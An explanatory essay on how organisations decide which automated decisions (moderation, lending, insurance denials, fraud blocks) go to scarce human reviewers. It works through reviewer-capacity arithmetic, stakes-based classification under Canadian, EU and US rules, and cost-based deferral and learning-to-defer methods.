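# Routing and escalation of automated decisions when human reviewers cannot check them all

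## Why automated decisions outrun the people who check them

Software now makes many decisions that clerks and analysts once made, such as whether a post stays online, whether an applicant gets a loan, or whether a bank transfer looks suspicious. Organisations usually employ people to check these decisions, but the software can make them far faster than anyone can read them. Routing is the set of rules that determines which decisions take effect automatically and which go to a person. Escalation passes a case from one reviewer to another with more skill or authority. An organisation normally writes these rules for a decision class, which is a group of decisions with similar subjects, possible harms and remedies. Removing spam comments and removing videos as terrorist propaganda are separate classes, even if the same model handles both.

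### One case, from score to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a video to a social platform. A machine-learning model, trained on videos that people labelled, computes a score estimating how harmful the video is. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) divides what happens next into classification (whether the video stays up), admission (whether a person will review it) and scheduling (which waiting video a reviewer opens next).

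Deferral means sending a case to a person instead of letting the system's decision stand, and the deferral threshold is the score at which this happens. Platforms commonly use two thresholds. The system removes a video without review if its score is above the upper threshold, and leaves it up without review if its score is below the lower one. Videos that score in between join the review queue, which holds deferred cases until a reviewer reaches them. A video must be either visible or hidden while it waits, so every queue has a default outcome, which is what happens to a case in the meantime, or permanently if no reviewer reaches it.

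When a reviewer does reach the video, the verdict settles the case and gives engineers a label for retraining the model. A video that nobody reviews yields no label, so the choice of which videos to defer to reviewers also affects the model's later scores.

The affected person may then appeal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives users a right to challenge decisions that remove their content, suspend their accounts or reduce their reach. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint procedures, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. That is a large number of mistakes, but 30% is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal.

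When someone applies for a loan, a model scores the application, and the lender's system approves it, refuses it or refers it to an underwriter. A refused applicant may ask for reconsideration. In a hospital, the score may be attached to a patient's record, and the system may refer the case to a nurse by sending an alert. The terms vary by field, but each process has a score, a point at which a person may step in, and a limited number of people to do so.

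### Acting wrongly and failing to act

An automated system produces a false positive when it acts but should not have, as when a platform removes a harmless video or a bank freezes an honest customer's account. It produces a false negative when it fails to act on a real problem, such as a harmful video or a transfer of laundered money.

Precision is the share of a system's actions that were right, and recall is the share of the cases needing action in which the system acted. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the values that large platforms reported about their own automated moderation in the EU for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.52 and an accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right) of 1.00. Taken at face value, the first two figures mean that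 4 in every 100 of its automated actions were mistaken and that the system missed 48 in every 100 of the items it should have caught. A system can miss half of the harmful posts and still be right almost all the time because harmless posts vastly outnumber harmful ones.

These figures should be read with caution because they are the companies' own calculations and do not all seem to measure the same thing. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for advertisements, a gap that is probably due more to definitions than to the quality of the two classifiers.

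The two errors also cause different losses, and the difference determines what a system should do with a case that nobody reviews. Lykouris and Weng give each kind of post an expected loss from keeping it and an expected loss from removing it. If keeping a certain kind of post has an expected loss of 3, because some of these posts are harmful, and removing it has an expected loss of 2, because others are not, the system should remove it. Human review can eliminate the remaining expected loss of 2. In the model it always does, because Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer sees the true loss from each post. Real reviewers make mistakes, particularly in a hurry, so the model gives an upper limit on what a review can achieve.

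### The throughput condition

Reviewers can only do so much in a day. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that require review in a period, and L is the reviewer time that one case takes at the required depth. The review load is V × L. The effective review capacity, C, is the reviewer time available in that period for review at that depth. The required depth matters because staff can record an approval in seconds, and a team that works this way appears to have far more capacity than it has.

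An invented organisation, used as the example from here on, illustrates the inequality. Its system makes 100,000 decisions a day. Its 40 reviewers each have 6 productive hours a day, or 14,400 minutes in total, and a proper review takes 6 minutes. They can therefore review 2,400 cases a day, or 2.4% of all decisions. But the system defers 10% of its decisions to them, and those 10,000 cases would take 60,000 minutes to review.

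Each day brings more than four times as many cases as the reviewers can check. If they spend 6 minutes on each case, 7,600 cases go unreviewed on the first day, and 38,000 are waiting after five days. To clear the queue every day, they could spend only 86 seconds on each case. Giving every case the full 6 minutes would take 167 reviewers.

When reviewers cannot keep up, errors get through and the organisation may not notice. Let V be the number of cases in a period, p the probability that a case contains an error, and d the probability that review detects it. Reviewers then find V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). If V doubles while the team, already fully occupied, stays the same size and checks each case just as thoroughly, reviewers see half as large a share of the cases, so d falls by half. They find the same number of errors as before, and every additional error goes undetected.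 A manager who tracks only the number of corrected errors would see no change and might conclude that all is well.

Spreading reviewers more thinly over all the cases can make their decisions worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who are allowed fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This evidence comes from one profession, but it is directly relevant to solving a reviewer shortage by lowering L.

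### Why hiring falls behind

A shortage of reviewers on a given day might only mean that the organisation should hire. Naito's main result concerns what happens over several years. Suppose the review load grows at a compound rate g, so that after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting value, while capacity grows in a straight line because the organisation adds the same number of reviewers each year. If a is that yearly addition as a fraction of the original capacity, and s is the ratio of capacity to load at the start, the load catches up when

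(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

For any g above zero, this happens in finite time, whatever the starting surplus or steady rate of hiring, because the left side grows exponentially and the right side only linearly.

If the same 40 reviewers start with 1,200 deferred cases a day and capacity for 2,400, then at 30% annual growth and with no hiring, the caseload reaches capacity after 2.6 years. Naito gives the same figure, ln 2 divided by ln 1.3, for the delay gained by doubling capacity at that growth rate. Hiring four more reviewers every year extends the time to about 3.9 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load, which few organisations could hope for, adds 11.4 years. Slowing growth has a larger effect relative to the size of the change. At 15% a year, the original team lasts about five years without hiring.

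The review load can also grow by 30% a year through smaller increases in the number of cases (V) and the review time per case (L), because the two multiply. If V rises by 15% a year and L by 13%, the load grows by about 30%.

The mathematics is elementary, as Naito acknowledges, and the result depends on its premises. Naito calls the inequality "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity" because nobody has fitted it to the records of a real reviewing body. There is also little evidence for compound growth. Naito reports that researchers who took up language models increased their preprint output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background, but this was a one-time jump, not an annual rate. If review capacity compounds at least as fast as the load, the load never overtakes it. Naito thinks this is unrealistic for trained human reviewers and assumes that AI tools can speed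 them up only by a bounded amount. Readers who expect those tools to improve year after year have reason to doubt that assumption.

Naito also limits the argument to fields where errors can do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation answers for the mistakes, and anyone may submit. The main examples are patent offices, courts and academic journals. A social platform resembles them in that anyone may post. In a hospital with a fixed medical staff, the caseload does not grow merely because text has become easier to produce, so better tools and more staff may well keep pace. The prediction about growth therefore does not apply to the hospital, although V × L ≤ C still applies on any given day.

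### The scale of real systems

The invented organisation is small compared with real social platforms. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million moderation actions that eight social platforms reported to the EU's public database for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The count covers only actions against content or accounts, not decisions to leave them alone. TikTok marked 91% of its actions as fully automated.

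TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators for the region, according to Social Media Today. It had reported 6,354 moderators in October 2024. If the 2026 staff had checked every removal, each moderator would have had to review roughly 220 per working day. In a six-hour day, that allows just over a minute and a half per removal, with no time for appeals or for uploads the system did not remove. Naito's model assumes that review capacity at least holds steady, but TikTok's headcount fell by two fifths.

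The moderation counts are too rough to support much more than claims about orders of magnitude. Trujillo and colleagues compared two official counts of the actions TikTok took on its own initiative to enforce its terms in the second half of 2025. The database listed 169 million, while the company's report listed 259 million. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated.

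Lending involves lower volumes but is automated to a similar degree. Upstart is an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks and credit unions. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reports that 91% of the loans Upstart enabled in the third quarter of 2025 needed no human intervention from the company. The figure comes from Upstart's own presentation and covers only loans that went ahead, so it does not show how many refusals a person reviewed.

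AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, create the same problem in ordinary companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, call it oversight saturation: agents act faster than their overseers can follow, and the activity multiplies with the number of agents. They warn that it can set in long before any visible failure. They recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, above which the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

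### What an organisation can still choose

The organisation with 40 reviewers is unlikely to hire another 127, and cutting each review to 86 seconds would leave too little time for a meaningful check. It has three other options, which it can combine.

Some classes of decision can run without review. If 7,600 of the 10,000 deferred cases belong to classes where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, reviewers can give the full 6 minutes to each of the other 2,400. Reid and colleagues propose a similar division, with automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones.

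If a class of automated decisions is too dangerous to run without review, the organisation can limit how many take effect each day so that reviewers can keep up. This protects the quality of review but delays decisions, and part of that burden falls on the people waiting for them.

Some days will still bring more deferred cases than the team can handle. The organisation can decide in advance what happens by default to those that arrive after capacity is used up, such as whether a video stays visible, a payment goes through or a loan application lapses. If it doesn't, those 7,600 cases a day keep whatever status the software gave them when they entered the queue.

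## Stakes: which classes of decision can run without review

The organisation with 40 reviewers has to find 7,600 deferred cases a day that can go without review. It should choose those with the lowest stakes, meaning the cases where a wrong decision would do the least harm, and keep its reviewers for the rest. EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, similarly recommends formal and fail-safe oversight where processing puts people's rights at high risk, and lighter checks elsewhere.

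### Severity, reversibility, reach and speed

Severity is how much an error harms the person it affects. Losing a comment does little harm, while losing insurance cover for an operation may do a great deal. Reversibility is how fully a later correction undoes that harm. A platform can fully restore a removed video, but a lender that approves a refused loan after someone else has bought the house does little for the applicant.

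Reach is the number of people affected by the same error. A faulty rule repeats its error on every form of the same type until somebody notices, so it can affect far more people than a clerk who misreads one form. Speed is how soon the harm follows the decision, and it matters because a reviewer can only prevent harm that has not happened yet. A declined card payment does most of its harm immediately, at the till, whereas the effects of a refused loan build up over days or weeks, which leaves time for someone to reconsider.

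These properties depend partly on the surrounding process. If a platform offers no appeal, even a trivial removal is permanent, and if appeals take a month, a removal the platform could undo in seconds lasts a month.

### One decision and a whole class

Errors that are trivial for each person affected can still add up to serious harm across a class of decisions. If a class contains N decisions in a period, each with a probability p of being wrong, and an error does an average harm h, the expected harm is N × p × h. Suppose 60,000 of the organisation's 100,000 daily decisions hide comments as spam, 1% of them wrongly, and each affected user spends five minutes getting the comment back. Users then spend a total of 50 hours a day dealing with 600 errors.

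The average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong, a rate of 1%. If 400 of those errors are among the 2,000 decisions about speakers of one minority language, the error rate is 20% for that group and about 0.6% for everyone else.

Repeated errors against the same people can do more harm than the same number of errors spread across many people. The Oversight Board independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and its paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how this happens on Facebook and Instagram. An account's past violations help determine its next penalty, and automated removals can accumulate fast enough to disable the account. A user's fifth wrongful removal may therefore do far more harm than the first, even if all five posts were equally unimportant.

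The errors in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were both concentrated and severe. *When is a decision automated* recounts that thousands of families fell into debt after a risk assessment that discriminated by race, and that the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. The government resigned in 2021 and called the algorithm institutionally racist. The system had not made the final decisions, so anyone classifying it by who signed them would have judged it fairly safe.

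### Stakes and confidence

A model's confidence is an estimate of how likely it is to be right. It can vary independently of the stakes, which are the consequences of being wrong. A spam filter may be only 60% confident about a comment, but hiding the comment by mistake does little harm. An insurer's model may be right about 99% of the treatments it rejects, but 10,000 rejections would still include 100 patients wrongly refused treatment.

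Confidence is also a poor guide in unfamiliar cases. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes distribution shift, in which a moderation tool performs worse on content that differs significantly from its training data. A tool can also miss context. In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, a user in Brazil posted pictures of breast cancer symptoms on Instagram, and a classifier trained to find nudity removed them, although Meta's rules allow nudity for medical and educational purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese.

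Meta then improved its detection of such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 items that the system would previously have removed. The figure doesn't measure how many of them were harmless, but it shows that a modest improvement in sorting can add to the reviewers' work.

An organisation should sort its classes of decision by stakes before it looks at confidence scores. It can then use the scores to help choose among the cases within a class.

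### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has a written procedure for setting rules about human involvement according to the stakes of a decision. Before a department puts an automated decision system into use, it must complete a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the 41 mitigation questions up to 77. Of the risk points, 52 are for questions about impact and 55 are for questions about the data. The impact questions cover areas including rights, health, economic interests, reversibility and duration.

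The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the typical effects of decisions at each of four levels and attaches requirements to each level. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points first deducts 15% from its risk score.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Human involvement |
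|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

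The last column follows the directive's text before the Government of Canada amended it on 24 June 2025. A draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between Levels II and III. It added that people should take part in quality assurance at the two lower levels and be able to override the system. The summary of the adopted changes in the government's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger senior accountability and better testing, but doesn't mention moving that line. In the government's May 2026 guidance, human involvement still increases with the level.

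A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and falls in Level III. If the department has earned the 15% deduction for mitigation measures, the same system scores 45% and drops to Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision. Some of these measures, such as a good recourse process, make errors easier to correct, but others, such as consultations, don't help a person whose application the system has wrongly refused.

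The scheme also adds up points from unrelated areas, so a system with the highest possible score for both impact and type of decision has 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. It needs about 26 more from areas such as data, algorithm design or project risk before a person must decide. Most systems with such serious effects would probably score those points, but this isn't guaranteed. A department that does not know the answer to a question must also select the lowest-scoring option, so ignorance about a system's effects can lower its level. An organisation that borrows the method could require human review for severe, irreversible harm whatever the total, and score unknown answers high.

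According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even systems that only help an officer who makes the final decision, so a Canadian equivalent of the Dutch risk assessment would need a level too. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, explains that directives like this one are internal rules. Officials who ignore them may face administrative consequences, but members of the public gain no rights from them.

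### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Law & More's *Automated decision-making* explains that people have a right not to be subject to such decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention. A lender that qualifies for either may therefore refuse loans automatically, provided that applicants can have a person review the refusal.

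A system that only produces a score can also fall under Article 22. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that the score was only preparation for it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held, as De Cooman explains, that a credit agency's assessment of a person's creditworthiness is itself an Article 22 decision if a third party bases its own decision decisively on the score. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes the same condition.

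The judgment affects how an organisation classifies its decisions. A company cannot lower the stakes of a refusal by splitting the process into two steps and calling the first one preparation. If staff almost always follow the score, a wrong score does the same harm as a wrong refusal, and the company should put both in the same class.

Courts and companies still have to settle which effects are significant enough to meet the legal threshold. Mike (2026) proposes distinguishing transactional non-selection from positional assessment. In transactional non-selection, a system passes someone over once, as when a shop's software shows a customer a different advertisement. In Mike's view, this does not cross the threshold. In positional assessment, a system flags, downranks or sanctions a person in a way that changes their standing and their access to later opportunities, as when a platform adds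 a strike to an account. The distinction is also useful outside the law for identifying effects that outlast the decision. However, it can understate the harm of losing a single opportunity, which may be serious if it was a job or a home.

The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps the threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

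### The EU AI Act and credit scoring

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, also requires human oversight of credit scoring. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a study from a Spanish consumer federation, lists credit scoring among the Act's high-risk uses and notes that fraud detection is not one of them. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. The article does not require a person to make every credit decision, so a lender could comply while deciding most applications without human review.

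This duty does not apply yet. CECU gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the related duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. But a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

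FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, warns about a "filter" in the Act that lets organisations exclude systems from the high-risk category if they perform simple or preparatory tasks, such as file handling. Inaccurate results from these systems can still affect people's rights, the same problem that arose with credit scores in SCHUFA.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

A single system often produces outcomes with very different stakes. One-sided automation therefore lets the system grant a request but allows only a person to refuse it. Administrative lawyers recognise the distinction between granting and refusing, and the volume edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024) treats favourable and unfavourable automated decisions separately. Canada's directive has a weaker safeguard for refusals, requiring departments at the higher impact levels to send the client an explanation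 with any decision that denies a benefit or service.

American health insurance provides the clearest examples. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a claim or a request for advance authorisation before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law does not cover approvals, so software can still grant them without this review.

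The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a protection against AI, but the enacted text never mentions AI. The Legislature had earlier considered a version that barred using AI to deny claims. The final wording is broader in one respect, because it also prevents a medical director from simply adopting the view of a nurse or an outside contractor. Insurers can still use AI to prepare a denial, so the law's effect depends heavily on how carefully the director reads the denial.

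California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that judgment.

A rule of this kind also limits the number of refusals. If a proper review takes 6 minutes and a doctor has 6 hours a day for reviews, the doctor can review 60 denials a day. An insurer that wants to issue 600 a day must have ten such doctors, approve more claims, or make people wait. Delay is a weakness of one-sided automation in general, because a patient who waits months for an answer may be no better off than one who is refused. Arizona's bill sets no time limit of its own.

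The other weakness of one-sided automation is that approvals can do harm. A borrower who cannot repay a loan may end up worse off than if the lender had refused it, and a bank that approves a fraudulent transfer harms the person whose money it was. One-sided automation suits classes of decision in which a wrongful approval mainly harms the organisation itself or is easy to reverse.

### Assigning classes to three routes

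An organisation can sort its classes of decision by the harm that errors could do. A person decides if the law requires it, or if one wrong decision could do serious harm that a later correction would not undo. In other classes, the same error could reach enough people, or fall heavily enough on one group, to become serious before anyone noticed. Those classes run within a cap, a limit on automated decisions that lets reviewers keep up. The remaining classes run without review, apart from appeals and a random sample that staff check to estimate the error rate.

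| Decision class | Harm to one person | Reach and speed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding spam comments | Small; the platform can restore the comment | Wide, but slow to add up | Run unreviewed |
| Approving treatment that a doctor has requested | Usually small; the insurer bears the cost | Limited to those who apply | Run unreviewed |
| Removing images under a nudity rule | Usually small, but strikes accumulate | One mistake can hit a whole subject, such as health education | Run within a cap |
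| Approving small consumer loans | Moderate; the lender can reschedule the debt | A faulty model may approve thousands before the first defaults | Run within a cap |
| Refusing a mortgage | Serious; the buyer may lose the home | Harm follows within weeks | Person decides |
| Disabling a long-standing account | Serious if the owner loses income or records | Immediate | Person decides |
| Denying treatment as medically unnecessary | Serious and sometimes permanent | Depends on the illness | Person decides |
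| Opening a benefit-fraud investigation | Serious; debt and family breakdown may follow | Errors may concentrate on one group | Person decides |

These assignments are judgments about typical cases, and local facts can change them. A lender that offers only €100 loans might let approvals run unreviewed, and a platform whose accounts hold nothing valuable might do the same with account closures. The two rows on lending differ because approving a small loan and refusing a mortgage are separate decision classes, even if the same model scores both. Sending only the likely mortgage refusals to manual underwriting, in which a person assesses the whole application, takes far less reviewer time than sending every application.

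### A card payment and a deleted photograph

When a shopper taps a card, the bank's software has a fraction of a second to accept or decline the payment. Most people can pay another way if it declines by mistake, but the harm is serious and immediate if the customer is stranded abroad or buying urgent medicine. A person should decide such cases, but no one can review a payment that quickly.

The bank can deal with this by dividing the decision. The software may block the payment, but only until the customer confirms it by text message or telephone. A person decides on any lasting measure, such as freezing the account or recording a fraud marker against the customer's name. This follows Mike's distinction between a single lost transaction and a change in someone's standing. The stranded traveller whose phone has no signal still can't confirm the payment, and the bank has to accept some errors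 of that kind or let more fraud through.

People can also review the blocking rule before the bank applies it. A rule that wrongly declines 0.5% of 2 million payments a day blocks 10,000 legitimate payments daily. Each block happens too quickly for a reviewer to prevent it, but staff could find the fault beforehand by testing the rule on past payments. A cap can pause the rule if blocks suddenly rise. The AI Act's oversight duty for credit scoring does not cover this rule because fraud detection is excluded.

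The other hard case is a small harm that nobody can undo. Suppose a storage service automatically deletes photographs it classifies as duplicates, and occasionally deletes an original that the owner can never recover. This loss is minor but permanent, so it does not fit Canada's levels well, because they pair little impact with reversible, brief effects and very high impact with irreversible, perpetual ones.

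If irreversibility alone were enough to require human review, reviewers would have to check every deletion and almost every other decision, since even a wrongly delayed email wastes time that someone cannot get back. The first question avoids this by covering only harm that is both serious and impossible to correct. The decision about the photographs therefore depends on the second question, and at millions of deletions a day the answer to that question is probably yes.

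Keeping deleted photographs for 60 days and telling the owner would take the service less staff time than a cap. Most errors would become reversible, so the class could run without review. Organisations should look for such changes before they assign reviewers, because a delay or an undo button takes the same amount of staff time however many decisions there are. A delay doesn't help when the content would be worthless later, as with a post announcing a concert that evening.

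### When people make more mistakes than the system

People sometimes make worse decisions than the system, so reserving high-stakes classes for them does not guarantee better results. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, acknowledges that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse. FRA notes that people who oversee AI may rely on it too much or miss its mistakes. Reviewers also disagree. Vargas Penagos describes a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament that Meta's systems flagged 45 times in 2023. One reviewer found a violation and another found none, so Meta had to ask its specialists, who concluded that the video broke no rules.

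The objection can be made precise. With p as the system's error rate and d as the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects an error, let f be the probability that the reviewer overturns a correct decision. Review reduces the number of errors only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers fix half of those errors, they remove one error per 100 decisions. If they also overturn more than about 1% of the correct decisions, they add more errors than they remove. As the system improves, it becomes harder for reviewers to reduce the total number of errors, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

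However, the inequality counts all errors equally, and errors in a high-stakes class rarely do equal harm. Suppose an insurer's system proposes 100 denials, 2 of them wrong, and a wrongful denial does 10 units of harm while a wrongful approval does 1. Without review, the harm is 20 units. Reviewers who correct one of the two wrongful denials but also overturn 5% of the 98 correct ones leave one wrongful denial and create about 5 wrongful approvals. The number of errors rises from 2 to about 6, but the harm falls from 20 units to about 15. Review can therefore reduce harm even when it makes decisions less accurate, which is the main argument for having people review refusals in one-sided automation.

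This reply depends on an assumed ratio of ten to one. In child protection, a wrong decision either way can be disastrous, because a family may lose a child without cause or a child may stay with someone dangerous. If the system makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, the calculation favours using it. An organisation can find out whether it does only by comparing people and software on the same cases, with outcomes that it can verify later. Vargas Penagos wrote in 2025 that human involvement would not yet make automated moderation less effective, but cited a 2020 work for the idea, and models have changed a great deal since then.

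People may still belong in the decision for reasons other than accuracy. Vargas Penagos draws on a list by Crootof and colleagues that includes giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects and making someone accountable for it. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to justify a denial even if software would have been right slightly more often. But these reasons apply only when the reviewer understands the case and can change the result. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that inadequate oversight can leave people worse off than before. Rushed approval provides neither accuracy nor accountability, so an organisation that reserves a class of decisions for people but has too few capable reviewers should make fewer of those decisions.

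## Deferral: which cases within a class go to a person

Cases in the same decision class can differ in the amount at stake and in how likely the decision is to be right. A bank's fraud system may block a €40 transfer on little better than a guess and a €40,000 transfer when fraud is almost certain. If the class is too risky to run without review but not so risky that a person must decide every case, the bank has to choose which transfers its reviewers will open.

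### Weighing a review against the harm it avoids

Let p be the probability that the system's decision on a case is wrong, h the harm if it is, and k the cost of a review, in the same units as h. If the decision stands, the expected harm is p × h. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks it, that harm disappears and the organisation pays k. It should defer the case when

p × h > k

C. K. Chow published the classic version of this rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. If each error carries a loss of 1 and each rejection a loss of c, the system should reject an input when its chance of being wrong is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to a choice between two labels. If c is 0.2, the system assigns the positive label when its probability is above 0.8, assigns the negative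 label when that probability is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. Platforms' use of two thresholds follows from the same reasoning. If c is above 0.5, the system should never reject, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time.

The thresholds change if the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Suppose that leaving a harmful post up does 10 units of harm, removing a harmless one does 2, and the reviewer time for one post counts as 0.5. If q is the probability that the post is harmful, leaving it up has an expected harm of 10 × q and removing it has an expected harm of 2 × (1 − q). The platform should leave the post up without review if q is below 5%, remove it without review if q is above 75%, and defer it to a reviewer otherwise.

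A review is worth most when q is about 17%, where keeping and removing the post each have an expected harm of 1.67. At 50%, automatic removal has an expected harm of only 1. Reviewing the posts with scores closest to 50% would therefore prevent less harm than reviewing the same number of posts with scores near 17%.

### Ranking cases when reviewer time is fixed

Chow's rule sets no limit on the number of reviews. If 10,000 cases a day pass the test and reviewers can handle only 2,400, the organisation also has to rank them. Each minute should go where it prevents the most harm, so a review that takes t minutes has a value of

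p × h / t

Staff sort the cases by this value, start at the top and stop when the day's time runs out.

Suppose the system has a 30% chance of being wrong about transfer A, an error would do 10 units of harm, and a review takes 6 minutes. Reviewing A prevents 0.5 units of harm per minute on average. The system has only a 2% chance of being wrong about transfer B, but an error would do 1,000 units of harm. Reviewing B takes 20 minutes and prevents 1 unit of harm per minute on average. Reviewers should open B first, even though the system is more likely to be right about it and the review takes longer.

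The organisation with 40 reviewers has 14,400 minutes a day. Suppose that it faces four types of case, including many like A and B.

| Type | Cases | Chance of error | Harm of an error | Minutes per review | Harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 |
| C | 1,000 | 10% | 48 | 6 | 0.8 |
| A | 1,500 | 30% | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |
| D | 2,000 | 45% | 4 | 6 | 0.3 |

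Types B and C take 10,000 minutes. The remaining 4,400 minutes are enough for 733 cases of type A and none of type D. In total, the reviewers avoid about 11,000 units of harm. If they had started with the cases the system was least certain about, they would have spent 12,000 minutes on type D and the rest on 400 cases of type A, and avoided only 4,800 units.

The last minute of the day goes to type A and avoids 0.5 units of harm, so a review that day is worth doing only if it avoids at least 0.5 units per minute. A 6-minute review must avoid at least 3 units, and a 20-minute review at least 10. This is Chow's rule again, with k equal to 0.5 × t for a review of t minutes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out the rule with a k that can differ from case to case, as it does here.

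A manager can also use the harm avoided by one more minute of review to decide whether to hire. Another reviewer would add 360 minutes a day and avoid about 180 units of harm in that time, which the manager can weigh against the reviewer's salary.

The value of reviewer time changes with the day's workload. If 500 type B cases arrive instead of 200, reviewing them takes 10,000 minutes, reviewers spend the rest of the day on type C, and the value of their time rises to 0.8. They then open no type A cases, even though those cases haven't changed, so a fixed deferral threshold can't suit both days.

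The ranking can waste a few minutes at the end of the day, when the next case is too long to fit, but this hardly matters if the longest review takes 20 of the day's 14,400 reviewer minutes. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all the day's cases as known in the morning, when they actually arrive hour by hour. The organisation therefore has to forecast the cutoff for review, or use an admission rule that raises it as the queue grows.

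The ranking also depends on estimates of harm that may be little more than guesses. If an error on transfer B would do 400 units of harm instead of 1,000, reviewing it is worth 0.4 per minute and A should go first.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

So far we have assumed that reviewers correct every error. If they correct only a share d of errors, the value of a review per minute falls to p × d × h / t. Suppose they correct 90% of errors on simple transfers like A but only 40% on complicated ones like B. Reviewing A is then worth 0.45 per minute and reviewing B 0.4, so A goes to a reviewer first.

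If reviewers also overturn 5% of the correct decisions on cases like B, and each of these mistakes does 100 units of harm, the expected harm avoided by a review falls from 8 units to about 3. That is less than 0.16 units per minute, which is lower than the rate for even type D.

A deferral rule based only on the system's uncertainty can send reviewers cases the model is more likely to get right, and leave the model cases a reviewer is more likely to get right. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about one case and the reviewer 55%, while on another the model has a 90% chance and the reviewer 98%. If the errors do equal harm, the model should decide the first case and the reviewer the second. A rule that defers whenever the model's confidence is below 80% would send the first case to the reviewer and leave the second to the model.

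### Learning to defer

Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, trains a system to predict whether the model or a person is more likely to be right about a case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace it to Madras and colleagues, who objected in 2018 that rejection rules based on the model's confidence ignore how well the human performs. Madras and colleagues trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, for one model and one person, and included the person's errors in the training loss.

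In the usual formulation, the loss is 1 if the final decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, whoever made it. The best rule is then to let the model decide the case when it is more likely to be right than every available reviewer, and otherwise to send the case to the reviewer most likely to be right.

Learning that rule from data is harder because the 0-or-1 loss is difficult to minimise directly, so researchers minimise an easier substitute. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed that the substitute Madras and colleagues had used was inconsistent, meaning that minimising it need not lead to the best rule even with unlimited data. They proposed a consistent substitute, which also gave better results in tests.

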